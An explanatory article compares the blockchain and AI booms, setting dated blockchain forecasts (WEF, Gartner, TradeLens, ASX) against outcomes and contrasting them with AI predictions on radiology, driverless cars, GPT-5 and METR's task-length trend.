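# Hype around blockchain and AI: why claims of disruption drown out gradual technical improvement

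## What are blockchain and AI, and what counts as hype?

Companies and investors promoted first blockchain and then artificial intelligence (AI) as technologies that would soon remake whole industries. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions, kept by many computers and designed so that past entries are hard to alter. Public excitement about it lasted from about 2015 to 2022. AI is a much older and broader field, but the boom that began in late 2022 rests mostly on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce language and code.

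Critics often compare the blockchain and AI booms as examples of *hype*, meaning promotion and excitement that raise expectations of a technology above what the evidence supports at the time. Whether the comparison is fair depends a good deal on what each technology does.

### How a blockchain works

When a bank keeps a ledger, its customers have to trust the bank not to lose, alter or leave out entries. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, explains how a group of strangers can keep the ledger instead. A user who wants to pay someone signs a transaction with a private key, a number that only that user holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The transaction then waits in a queue until one of the participating computers gathers a batch of transactions into a block and publishes it. The other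 computers check every transaction and reject the block if any is invalid.

A hash function links the blocks. It turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint of fixed length, called a hash, and even the smallest change to the data produces a completely different hash. With SHA-256, the function that Bitcoin uses, the input "1" gives a string beginning 6b86b273 and the input "2" gives one beginning d4735e3a. Each block contains the hash of the block before it. If someone edits a payment in block 100, that block's hash no longer matches the copy stored in block 101, so anyone with a copy of the chain can detect the change.

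A forger could recompute all the later hashes, so Bitcoin and similar networks make that take a lot of computation. Under this scheme, called proof of work, whoever publishes a block must first find a number that, when added to the block's header, gives a hash starting with enough zeros. The only known method is guessing. Yaga and colleagues ran a toy version of the puzzle on an old computer. Finding a hash with six leading zeros took 10,730,896 guesses and 54 seconds, and seven took 934,224,175 guesses and 78 minutes. Each digit of the hash has sixteen possible values, so an extra zero multiplies the work by sixteen on average. The increase here was 87-fold because the second run was unlucky. Checking an answer takes a single hash. A forger would have to solve the puzzle again for the altered block and every block after it, and overtake a network that is still adding new ones.

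Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty every 2,016 blocks to keep the pace near one block every ten minutes, so faster machines do not make the ledger faster. Other networks replace the puzzle with proof of stake. In its simplest form, this is a lottery weighted by how much currency each participant has locked up, so someone with 42% of the stake publishes 42% of the blocks. Businesses that already know one another can avoid most of this work with a "permissioned" blockchain, on which only authorised members publish. If a single organisation grants the permissions, though, everyone has to trust it, whereas Bitcoin does not require trust in a central party.

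None of this ensures that the entries are true. A blockchain can show that nobody has altered the record of a coffee shipment, but not that the sacks held coffee. In 2018, Yaga and colleagues were already worried about people applying the technology to everything, and wrote: "It is not magical; it will not solve all problems."

### Tokens and what people built with them

A token is a tradable digital unit recorded on a blockchain. Some tokens, such as bitcoin, are part of the blockchain itself. Most others depend on a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. The participating computers all execute the same code, must arrive at the same result, and record it. For interchangeable tokens, the contract keeps a list of addresses and how many tokens each one owns (Mell and Yaga, 2024, *Non-Fungible Token Security*). When someone sends a token, the contract updates the list.

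In an initial coin offering (ICO), a project sells new tokens to the public to fund its development. Buyers usually get no share in a company, only tokens that may become useful if someone builds the network. In *Blockchain Networks*, Lesavre, Varin and Yaga (2021) warn that some projects claim a use for tokens that mainly serve to raise money and may even make the network harder to use. They add that other tokens have little use when issued but gain one later. This can make the two kinds hard to tell apart at the time of sale.

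A stablecoin is a token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Lesavre and colleagues distinguish stablecoins that holders can redeem, because the issuer keeps a reserve, from synthetic ones. Synthetic stablecoins track the dollar's price through rules that adjust the supply, and their holders have no right to exchange them for dollars.

A non-fungible token (NFT) is unique and typically points to something else, such as a digital picture. Mell and Yaga stress that an NFT is a record, not the asset itself, and that buying one may convey no legal rights over the asset. Someone paid $69.3 million for an NFT in 2021 without acquiring the copyright in the artwork. An NFT of the first tweet sold for $2.9 million the same year, but the highest bid at a later auction was $280, a fall that required no fault in the software.

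### Language models and agents

A large language model is a very large mathematical function. Software cuts a text into words and pieces of words, and the function gives a probability for every piece that might come next. (Engineers call these pieces tokens too. They have nothing to do with the tradable kind.)

The function contains billions of adjustable numbers, which start out random. Given "The capital of France is", an untrained model rates "Paris" no higher than thousands of other continuations. The training program then nudges all the numbers in the direction that would have made "Paris" likelier, and repeats this over trillions of pieces of text. It is designed to lower −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. This quantity is 4.6 when *p* is 0.01 and about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9. Lowering it across a whole library of text requires more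 than spelling, so the numbers come to encode grammar, many facts, and a fair amount about how arguments and computer programs usually go. Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check. To write, the system picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and runs the function again.

Such a model can produce fluent but false statements because a wrong date in the right format is still a likely sequence of text. The later training reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

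An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools. The model writes a command, for example to open a file or run a test. An ordinary program executes the command and adds the result to the model's text, and the model writes the next command. Errors add up quickly. If each of 20 steps independently succeeds 98% of the time and no mistakes are corrected, the whole task succeeds about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). If each step succeeds 99.5% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 90% of the time. Real agents do catch some of their own mistakes, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows how an improvement of 1.5 percentage points per step, too small to make headlines, can turn an unreliable agent into a useful one.

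People can work out a blockchain's main property, resistance to tampering, from its design, but developers and users have to test a language model to find out what it can do. As a result, people who disagree about AI hype often end up arguing about those tests.

### Hype, disruption, improvement and bubbles

Arguments about both technologies mix up several distinct ideas, which an invented example can help separate. Suppose a small firm sells a controller for supermarket freezers. In a trial in twelve shops, the controller cuts the existing freezers' electricity use by 8%. This is an *incremental improvement*, a measurable gain in cost, speed, reliability or ability that builds on an existing system.

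The founder then tells a trade conference that the controller will put refrigeration engineers out of work within three years. This is a *claim of disruption*, a statement that a technology will soon replace existing firms, jobs or institutions. (Business scholars use "disruption" more narrowly. Clayton Christensen, who made the word popular in the 1990s, meant a process in which a cheaper and at first inferior product wins customers whom established firms neglect, then improves until it takes their main market.) Whether a claim of disruption is hype depends on the evidence for it. The founder's forecast is hype because it rests on twelve shops and no data on repairs, though the same forecast might be sober if several years of repair records supported it.

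A claim can also be hype without mentioning disruption. Say the firm advertises "savings of up to 30%". One shop did save 30%, because its old thermostat was broken. The advertisement is accurate and the saving it describes is modest, but most shopkeepers who read it will still expect too much.

Next the firm sells shares. If it can expect to earn $2 million a year indefinitely and investors want a 10% return, the shares are together worth about $2 million ÷ 0.10, or $20 million. But they trade at $200 million because buyers expect to resell them for $300 million next spring. This is a *speculative bubble*, a rise in prices beyond what expected earnings justify, sustained by the hope of selling at a higher price. When the price drops back to $20 million, shareholders who bought at the top have lost 90% of their money, though the controller still saves 8% of the electricity.

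So a crash is poor evidence that a technology does not work, and shares in a working technology are not necessarily cheap. According to *After Hype*, a book on how the digital economy manages expectations, every bubble involves hype, but plenty of hype never produces a bubble. Real booms are harder to judge than the freezer firm because people disagree about future earnings, whereas the example took the $2 million as given.

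### Does "hype" mean false?

Nerlich (2012), writing about hype and public trust in science, cites an Oxford dictionary that defines the verb "hype" as promoting a product "with extravagant publicity". By this definition, hype implies excess but not necessarily falsehood. Nerlich asks when such publicity becomes fraud, and points out that hindsight is not always available to settle the question.

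In *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, the philosopher Intemann (2020) defines hype more precisely as exaggerating the benefits of some research or product, or the evidence for them, in a way that hides risks or invites conclusions the evidence does not warrant. No single statement has to be false. Intemann's main example is a 2016 newspaper story about stem cell therapy for stroke. The article acknowledged that the trial had eighteen patients and could test only safety. But it led with researchers "stunned" that a patient could walk again, and it stressed the treatment's safety although six of the eighteen had suffered serious adverse effects. Omitting information can mislead readers in the same way as overstating it. Intemann distinguishes hype from fraud, and classes the blood-testing company Theranos as fraud because it fabricated claims about what its technology could do.

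This definition depends on value judgements about what a given audience needs from the communication and how much evidence is enough, given the harm if the claim is wrong. The same optimistic paragraph may be acceptable in a grant proposal, where experts can discount it, but hype in a press release. Intemann also uses "hype" only for exaggerated optimism and calls the exaggeration of risks "alarmism". That distinction is hard to apply to AI. For example, a forecast that software will soon do all office work is a warning to clerks and a promise to investors, and it can lead both to overestimate what the software can do.

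Other scholars think examining individual statements is the wrong way to understand hype. Michalec (2025), in *Will the bubble burst?*, defines hype as a pervasive phenomenon that involves promotion, exaggerated claims, "collective frenzy", leadership and strong emotion, and that influences markets, politics and the media. Michalec describes making the same criticisms of "smart cities", "connected cities" and "digital twins", which were similar ideas about urban sensors and mapping that innovators kept renaming and promoting again. *Towards mapping and defining critical hype studies* goes further and treats hype as "not mere exaggeration or distortion" but a condition tied to funding, legitimacy and power that shapes which futures people consider possible.

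The broad definitions rightly recognise that a boom takes more than a single exaggerated sentence. But if attracting money is part of what hype is, then "hype attracts money" becomes true by definition and nobody can test it. The definition given at the outset, expectations above what the evidence supports at the time, still covers collective excitement and can be checked. Under that definition, whether a forecast was hype depends on whether its author had good grounds for it, not on whether it came true. Using the word also doesn't require accepting the "hype cycle", the consultancy Gartner's curve on which expectations rise, peak, fall and partly recover.

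### Timeline of the two booms

- **2008–2009:** An unknown author using the name Satoshi Nakamoto publishes the Bitcoin paper, and the Bitcoin network starts the following year.
- **July 2015:** Ethereum, a blockchain built to run smart contracts, goes live.
- **2017:** ICOs boom. Bitcoin reaches nearly $20,000 in December.
- **2018:** Token prices collapse. Bitcoin ends the year below $4,000.
- **2021:** The NFT market peaks at $18 billion, by Mell and Yaga's figure.
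- **May and November 2022:** The stablecoin TerraUSD loses its dollar peg in May. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX files for bankruptcy in November.
- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model.
- **March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model.
- **October 2025:** Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, becomes the first company with a market value of $5 trillion.
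- **6 October to 20 November 2026:** Nvidia's shares fall 47.5% and the Nasdaq Composite index falls 17.9%, according to Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*.

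## What was promised for blockchain, and what came of it?

Promoters of blockchain made many predictions with dates, so their claims can be checked. An early and much-quoted one comes from the World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015), which asked more than 800 executives and technology specialists when various technologies would reach a "tipping point". For blockchain, this meant 10% of world GDP being stored on it, and the average answer was 2027. CoinDesk's *World Economic Forum Survey Projects Blockchain 'Tipping Point' by 2023* reports that 57.9% expected this by 2025, and 73.1% expected a government to be collecting taxes through a blockchain by that year. The survey defined blockchain as a technology that "replaces the need for third-party institutions" in finance, contracts and voting, which was itself a claim of disruption.

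The language got stronger as money came in. The World Economic Forum's press release *Blockchain* (2017) announced a coming internet era "even more disruptive and transformative than the current one". In July 2019 Gartner (2019) forecast that blockchain would add slightly more than $176 billion of business value by 2025 and over $3.1 trillion by 2030. Three months later Gartner (2019) repeated the $3.1 trillion forecast but expected half of it by 2025, nearly nine times its July figure for that year. Gartner's undated marketing page *Blockchain Technology* predicted that blockchain would help move and track $2 trillion of goods and services a year by 2023.

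The best-known estimate of what blockchain could save banks came from *The Fintech 2.0 Paper* (2015), by the venture fund Santander InnoVentures with the consultancy Oliver Wyman and the investment firm Anthemis. It said banks could save $15–20 billion a year by 2022.

| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of world GDP stored on blockchains (World Economic Forum) | 2027 on average | About 20 million bitcoins at $41,000 each come to $0.8 trillion, or 0.7% of world GDP. All cryptocurrencies together stayed under 4% at their October 2025 peak. |
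| A government collects taxes through a blockchain (CoinDesk) | 2025 | Ohio (briefly) and Colorado have accepted cryptocurrency, but payment companies convert it and hand the state dollars. |
| Banks save $15–20 billion a year (*The Fintech 2.0 Paper*) | 2022 | No one has documented savings near this size. JPMorgan's blockchain unit handled about $2 billion a day in late 2024, against roughly $10 trillion for the whole bank. |
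| $176 billion of business value (Gartner, July 2019), or about $1.5 trillion (Gartner, October 2019) | 2025 | Nobody measures this quantity, so neither figure can be scored. |
| $3.1 trillion of business value (Gartner, both releases) | 2030 | Not yet due. From the July figure for 2025, it requires growth of 77% a year. |
| $2 trillion of goods and services tracked a year (Gartner) | 2023 | The most prominent shipping platform closed early that year. |
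| Blockchain secures public elections (various promoters) | No fixed date | Small trials only. West Virginia tried a voting app in 2018 and dropped it in 2020. |

Some of these forecasts were badly defined. GDP is what an economy produces in a year, so it can't be "stored" on a blockchain. It can only serve as a rough yardstick for the value of assets on blockchains, and by that yardstick the forecast looks certain to miss. Gartner's "business value" is an even worse measure, because a firm that installs a new database, cleans up its records and adds a blockchain has no obvious way to tell which change produced the saving.

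The voting claims failed because of a design flaw. In the West Virginia trial, 144 voters abroad used an app called Voatz, which recorded ballots on a blockchain. *The Ballot is Busted Before the Blockchain* (2020), by the MIT researchers Specter, Koppel and Weitzner, found that an attacker who controlled a voter's phone could change the vote before it reached the ledger, which would then preserve the wrong vote. In March 2018, news outlets reported that Sierra Leone had held the world's first blockchain election, but the country's electoral commission replied that it had not used blockchain. Agora, a Swiss start-up accredited as an observer, had kept its own tally of some of the ballots.

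More cautious assessments appeared at the time, sometimes in the same documents as the large forecasts. FM magazine's *Blockchain vendors need to focus on buyers' needs* (2019) repeated the $3.1 trillion forecast but also reported that businesses struggled to see what blockchain would add to their existing processes. Gartner (2022) reported that on average 45% of chief information officers had no interest in blockchain between 2016 and 2021. In BIIA's *Top blockchain challenges for CIOs*, just below another forecast of over $3 trillion, the Gartner analyst Avivah Litan calls blockchain "a gradual evolution with incremental improvement" and not a big revolution, a description that has so far proved more accurate than the forecast.

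### The ICO boom and crash

While companies ran trials, the public bought tokens in initial coin offerings (ICOs). Some listed companies added "blockchain" to their names. The accounting firm PwC and the Crypto Valley Association, a Swiss industry group, counted 552 ICOs that raised $7.0 billion in 2017 and 1,132 that raised $19.7 billion in 2018. Two sales accounted for almost 30% of the 2018 total. The company Block.one raised about $4.1 billion for a blockchain called EOS, and the messaging service Telegram raised $1.7 billion for its own blockchain. US regulators sued Telegram, which abandoned its plan in 2020 and agreed to return $1.2 billion to investors. Block.one released its software, but paid a penalty of $24 million, about 0.6% of what it had raised, for selling unregistered securities.

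The common claim that around 80% of ICOs were scams comes from Satis Group, an ICO advisory firm, which in 2018 classed 78% of offerings that way. Satis counted a project as a scam if its founders never intended to build anything with the money, or if "the community" of token traders considered it one, a loose test. These projects accounted for only 11% of the money raised, or $1.34 billion out of $11.9 billion. Even that is probably too high, because it includes $600 million that the founder of AriseBank, a supposed bank, boasted of raising. US prosecutors later put AriseBank investors' losses at a little over $4 million. So most of the money went to projects that at least meant to build something, even though most ICOs may well have been fraudulent or worthless.

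Start-ups that meant to build something often failed anyway. In *Digital Tulips?*, the finance researchers Benedetti and Kostovetsky used Twitter activity to judge whether start-ups were still operating, and found that only 44.2% were active 120 days after their ICO ended. Among those whose tokens reached an exchange, the figure was 84%. A silent Twitter account doesn't prove that a company has failed, but it is a fair clue for a firm whose main asset was public interest.

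Prices then collapsed for good and bad projects alike. Ether, the currency of Ethereum, fell from about $1,400 in January 2018 to about $85 that December, a loss of 94%. Most ICOs had taken payment in ether, so the budgets of projects that had not sold it shrank too. Yet token sales could work, and Ethereum itself had used one in 2014 to raise around $18 million for its early development. By 2017 almost anyone with a website and a document describing a plan could use the same method.

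### The falls of 2022

Bitcoin recovered, reached about $69,000 in November 2021 and fell below $16,000 a year later. Two failures with different causes did much of the damage in 2022.

TerraUSD was a stablecoin with no dollars behind it. Its rules let anyone exchange one TerraUSD for $1 worth of newly created Luna, a second token. If TerraUSD slipped to 98 cents, traders could buy it, swap it for a dollar of Luna, sell the Luna and keep 2 cents, and their buying would push the price back up. This worked as long as people wanted Luna. Redeeming one TerraUSD created 0.0125 Luna when Luna traded at $80, but 100 Luna when it traded at one cent. When many holders cashed out at once in May 2022, each redemption pushed Luna's falling price lower, so the next one created even more Luna. Within about a week, the supply of Luna grew from around 350 million to 6.5 trillion, and the two tokens lost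 some $40 billion in value. The code ran as written, but its designers had assumed there would always be buyers for Luna.

FTX, by contrast, was an ordinary company that held customers' money and kept their balances in its own database. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, let a sister trading firm spend the deposits, which left a gap of about $8 billion, and a US court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. No blockchain malfunctioned, but millions of people had handed their coins to new intermediaries with weaker supervision than a bank, even though blockchain's promoters had promised to remove the need for trusted intermediaries.

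### TradeLens

The business projects sold no tokens, so speculation does not explain why they failed. In 2018, IBM and the shipping company Maersk announced a joint platform, TradeLens, to limit the industry's costly paper trail (Gronholt-Pedersen, 2022, *Maersk, IBM Discontinue Shipping Blockchain Platform*). The paperwork was a real problem, as Maersk had found in 2014 when it followed a refrigerated shipment from East Africa to Europe. The shipment passed through nearly 30 people and organisations, with more than 200 exchanges between them. TradeLens was meant to bring all the world's maritime logistics into a single system, according to PierNext's *The closure of TradeLens*, an analysis from the Port of Barcelona.

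The platform, TradeLens, would let exporters, ports, customs offices and carriers post documents and events, such as a container leaving a ship, to a permissioned blockchain. Each would see only the entries it was authorized to see. ABI Research notes that by mid-2019 five of the six largest ocean carriers had already joined, and together they carried more than half of the world's container cargo.

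In November 2022 the partners gave up on TradeLens. Maersk (2022) said that they had "successfully developed a viable platform" but had not achieved the "full global industry collaboration" it needed, so TradeLens had not become commercially viable. TradeLens's own statement, reported by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), also blamed a lack of cooperation in a highly fragmented industry. The announcement gave no figure for the venture's cost. Maersk had an interest in praising the software, but PierNext also credits the project with showing that blockchain can solve several problems in tracing cargo.

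A blockchain is supposed to help parties who do not fully trust one another. Maersk's competitors mainly worried about feeding commercial data into a business that their largest rival partly controlled, rather than about someone secretly editing a bill of lading. In 2018 the head of the German carrier Hapag-Lloyd publicly complained that the project needed to belong to the whole industry, and the company joined only a year later. A tamper-resistant ledger does not settle who owns the platform, sets the fees or profits, and it does not get small ports to enter their data. Shipping firms can share data without a blockchain by agreeing on common formats and exchanging messages between ordinary databases. The large carriers set up an association in 2019 to write such standards.

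Other consortia also failed. The bank-owned trade finance network we.trade and the insurers' venture B3i both became insolvent in 2022. Contour, a trade finance network that had announced a link with TradeLens in May 2022, closed in 2023.

### The Australian Securities Exchange

ASX, which runs Australia's main stock exchange, had an advantage over TradeLens because it did not need to persuade competitors to join. Every broker has to use its settlement system, CHESS, which dates from 1994. CHESS records who owns which shares and completes trades two business days after they take place.

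In January 2016 ASX bought a stake in Digital Asset, a New York start-up, and asked it to develop a replacement for CHESS on a distributed ledger. ASX decided to go ahead in December 2017. Brokers and share registries keep their own records and regularly check them against those in CHESS. Under the new design they could run a computer that held a synchronised copy of the entries relevant to them, and would no longer need these checks. ASX postponed the planned launch from 2021 to 2022, and then to April 2023.

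ASX's blockchain project never launched. The consultancy Accenture reviewed it in 2022 and judged that the core software was only 63% complete and had serious design problems. In November ASX stopped work and announced that it would write off A$245–255 million before tax. It later offered up to A$70 million to brokers and other customers who had spent money preparing for the change. In 2024 the securities regulator sued ASX, alleging that it had misled the market in February 2022 by saying the project was on track.

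Large software replacements often fail, with or without a blockchain, partly because of poor management. But the ledger made this one harder and added little benefit. ASX would have decided who could join, run the system and kept the legally binding record, so participants would have had to trust it just as before. Firms that did not want to host a copy of the ledger could connect by ordinary electronic messages, so the new system had to support both ways of working. A central operator can also give its customers live access to data through a conventional database. ASX effectively accepted this in November 2023, when it chose an existing product from the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services that did not use a distributed ledger.

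### Forty-three projects in international development

Aid agencies heard similar promises about land registries, identity documents and cash payments. In 2018 three evaluators, John Burg, Christine Murphy and Jean Paul Pétraud, looked for results on behalf of MERL Tech, a network for people who monitor and evaluate aid programmes. They found 43 uses of blockchain online, most described in glowing terms, but none with documentation of the claimed results. They then contacted several of the firms involved, and none would share data on outcomes.

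Many of these projects were only pilots, and unpublished results are not necessarily bad. But the review does show that the confident descriptions circulating in 2018 were close to hype, because no public evidence supported them.

One project from the period did report a measurable saving. In 2017 the UN's World Food Programme began paying for refugees' groceries in Jordan through a blockchain system called Building Blocks, and it reported cutting bank fees by about 98%. The saving came from keeping the refugees' accounts in-house and paying the shops in bulk, where the agency had previously paid a bank for each transfer. At first the World Food Programme ran the whole blockchain itself, and an ordinary database could have done the same accounting.

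### Ethereum's improvements

Meanwhile, the engineers who maintain public blockchains solved some of the problems that critics had pointed to. The biggest change came on 15 September 2022, when Ethereum replaced proof of work with proof of stake. Its developers had planned this almost from the start, and it took them about seven years. They ran the new system in parallel from December 2020, then switched the network over without stopping it, while it held well over $100 billion of assets.

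In a study for the Ethereum software company ConsenSys, the Crypto Carbon Ratings Institute estimated that Ethereum's yearly electricity use fell by 99.99%, from about 22.9 million megawatt-hours (the consumption of some two million American homes) to 2,600 (about 250 homes). ConsenSys had an interest in the result, but the size of the drop is not in serious doubt, because the network no longer rewards anyone for guessing hashes. Ether lost around a tenth of its value on the day of the change.

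The switch did not make transactions cheaper. Each Ethereum block holds a limited number of transactions, so users bid for space, and the average fee exceeded $50 on some days in 2021. Secondary networks called rollups reduced the cost. A rollup processes transactions on its own computers, compresses the results of a large batch and posts them to Ethereum as a single entry. If the posting costs $20 and the batch holds 1,000 payments, each user's share is 2 cents. To keep the operator honest, some rollups give anyone about a week to prove that a result is wrong, and others attach a mathematical proof that it is right. In March 2024, Ethereum's developers added cheaper storage for these batches, which the network deletes after about 18 days. Fees on the large rollups dropped from tens of cents to a few cents or less.

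On most rollups, one company decides the order of transactions, so users again depend on a central operator, at least for prompt service. But these incremental improvements helped Ethereum users more than any forecast about world GDP did.

### Stablecoins and tokenised funds

Stablecoins are the closest blockchain has come to a mass product. By early 2026, people and firms held a little over $300 billion of them. Unlike TerraUSD, nearly all of these were redeemable and backed by reserves. A July 2025 US law requires issuers to hold at least one dollar of safe assets for every dollar token.

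Most stablecoin transfers are not payments, so it is misleading to compare their total value with that of the card networks, as promoters like to do. The consultancy McKinsey and the data firm Artemis estimated in early 2026 that stablecoins were changing hands at a rate of about $35 trillion a year, but that only around $390 billion, roughly 1%, went on payments such as invoices, wages and money sent to relatives. The rest was mainly trading, automated activity and firms moving funds between their own accounts. Real payments, more than half of them between businesses, had more than doubled in a year but were still only about 0.02% of all payments worldwide.

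Stablecoins are useful to some people. A transfer takes seconds at any hour and costs little, and someone in a country with high inflation can hold dollars without an American bank account. But converting the tokens into local cash adds a fee, which headline comparisons tend to leave out. The two largest issuers, Tether and Circle, hold the reserves and can freeze tokens. Stablecoins therefore succeeded by relying on the kind of trusted third party that the 2015 survey expected blockchain to replace.

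Tokenised funds follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. A fund manager buys short-term US government debt and issues tokens that represent shares in the fund. Holders can transfer the tokens at night or at weekends and pledge them as security for a loan. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, launched such a fund in March 2024. By early 2026 tokenised funds held roughly $10 billion, compared with nearly $8 trillion in conventional US money market funds. In 2022 Boston Consulting Group had predicted that tokenised assets would reach $16 trillion by 2030, or 10% of world GDP, the same share as in an earlier forecast with an earlier date.

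### AI, cryptography and the price fall of December 2026

All tokens depend on cryptography, and in 2026 AI models began to find weaknesses in it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two new attacks. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other works on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected systems in use. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that outsiders can easily check a full attack like the one on HAWK by running the code to see whether it recovers keys. A machine-checked proof helps with the AES result, which is a subtler speed-up, but human experts still have to confirm that the theorem describes the right problem.

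On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist quantum computers, and cited recent discoveries by AI companies. Bitcoin then fell from more than $59,000 to about $51,000 on 3 December before recovering slightly, according to CBS News' *Bitcoin is tanking amid rising quantum computing risks. Here's why*. Two days later it fell below $42,000, its lowest level since January 2024 (Cabral, 2026, *Bitcoin nears three-year low as AI encryption fears grow*). It fell further later that day, to about half its level of 4 November, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026).

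Fear about cryptography was clearly one cause. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026) quotes James Butterfill, head of research at the investment firm CoinShares, as saying it drove the selling on 3 December "in significant part". But analysts in The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) also point to a market already wary of risk and expecting higher interest rates. Mawson (2026), in *Bitcoin buckles as AI rattles encryption*, adds the $6.3 billion theft from the exchange Binance in October and uncertainty over US regulation. The timing supports these other explanations, because Bitcoin had already lost more than half its value between its peak above $126,000 in October 2025 and the NSA's warning. It then lost almost another third in three days.

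Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet", pose no immediate threat to the public and are unrelated to the lattice cryptography papers that Anthropic had released on 30 November. Some of the coverage conflates the weaknesses with those papers. *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026), for example, includes an assurance from the exchange Coinbase that the research "does not break Bitcoin or Ethereum", but this assurance concerned the lattice papers and came before the NSA's warning.

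The companies have not disclosed which methods are weak. Euronews' *Bitcoin sinks to two-year low after NSA warning on AI and cryptography* (2026) reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that two common ones are affected, including the one Bitcoin uses to sign transactions. This precaution is far from evidence that anyone can forge a bitcoin payment. Someone who could would be able to spend other people's coins, but the hashes that link the blocks would still protect past entries from alteration.

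The remedy is to change the signature method. Anthropic and OpenAI control their own systems and plan to finish the change in the first half of 2027. Nobody controls Bitcoin, so its developers, miners and users would have to agree on a new method and then move their coins. The bank Standard Chartered gave this slow process as a reason for halving its forecast of bitcoin's 2027 price to $100,000, which was more than twice the price that day.

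## What has been promised for AI, and what has happened so far?

Most blockchain forecasts whose target dates have passed were too optimistic. Some AI forecasts were also too optimistic, while others were too pessimistic. Prominent people expected AI to replace radiologists and drivers years before it could, while professional forecasters and at least one leading mathematician expected AI to take much longer to handle advanced mathematics than it did.

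### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten.

Both dates have passed. According to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), US radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and radiologists' average pay had reached $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Hospitals had software available, since US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology.

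The forecast was partly right about AI's ability, because within a few years some models could match specialists at spotting a particular condition on a scan. But a typical model looks for only one or a few conditions, and Mousa reports that accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from an unfamiliar hospital. The prediction about jobs also left out most of radiologists' work. One study that Mousa cites found that they spend only 36% of their time interpreting images. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that his original statement had been too broad, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

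### Driverless cars

Car makers and technology companies were even more specific about dates.

| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people can ride in driverless cars (Sergey Brin of Google, 2012) | 2017 | Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. |
| A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York (Elon Musk, 2016) | End of 2017 | Tesla missed the date. |
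| Ford supplies cars without steering wheels to ride-hailing services (Ford, 2016) | 2021 | Ford gave up on its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022. |
| Most Lyft rides take place in self-driving cars (John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016) | 2021 | Lyft sold its self-driving unit that year. |
| A million Tesla robotaxis are on the road (Elon Musk, 2019) | 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car. |

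Impressive demonstrations encouraged these forecasts, but a demonstration drive is weak evidence of safety because even human drivers rarely crash. In the places where Waymo first operated, human drivers had about 2.78 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 360,000 miles. A driverless car would need to travel roughly a million miles without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower.

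Waymo has now driven far more than that. Kusano and colleagues, who work for the company, counted every crash with a reported injury, whoever was at fault, and divided by the miles driven with nobody at the wheel. They compared this rate with police records of human crashes in the same areas, adjusted for unreported crashes. Over the first 7.1 million miles, to October 2023, Waymo's cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, 85% fewer than human drivers. By June 2026 the cars had driven more than 270 million miles, and Waymo put the reduction at 82%, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The reduction has held roughly steady over 38 times the distance, which makes the estimate much firmer. That is still too few miles to tell whether the cars prevent deaths, because at the average US rate human drivers would have had only about three fatal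 crashes over that distance.

Waymo's paid rides grew from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025 and more than half a million in November 2026. That month, California barred its cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, and the company paused freeway rides across the country. Driverless taxis now work in some cities and on some roads, nearly a decade after the date Brin gave.

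### GPT-5 and the length of software tasks

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after months of promotion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said on a podcast that watching the model answer a difficult question made him feel "useless". At the launch, he compared using it to talking to an expert with a PhD. Users soon posted maps on which GPT-5 had made up names for American states. Many asked for the previous model back, and commentators wondered whether progress had stalled.

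In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that the length of software tasks that models can complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR calls this length a model's time horizon. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating a model's chance of success, *p*, to the time the task takes a person, *t*. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, the curve is close to *p* = 1/(1 + *t*/*h*), where *h* is the time horizon, about one hour. The model would therefore succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

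GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for OpenAI's best model four months earlier. This matched or slightly exceeded the trend, so users' disappointment came from the expectations OpenAI had set.

A single product launch is just as poor a guide to AI trends. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's effects to be gradual, warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that disappointment with GPT-5 was the wrong reason to agree with them.

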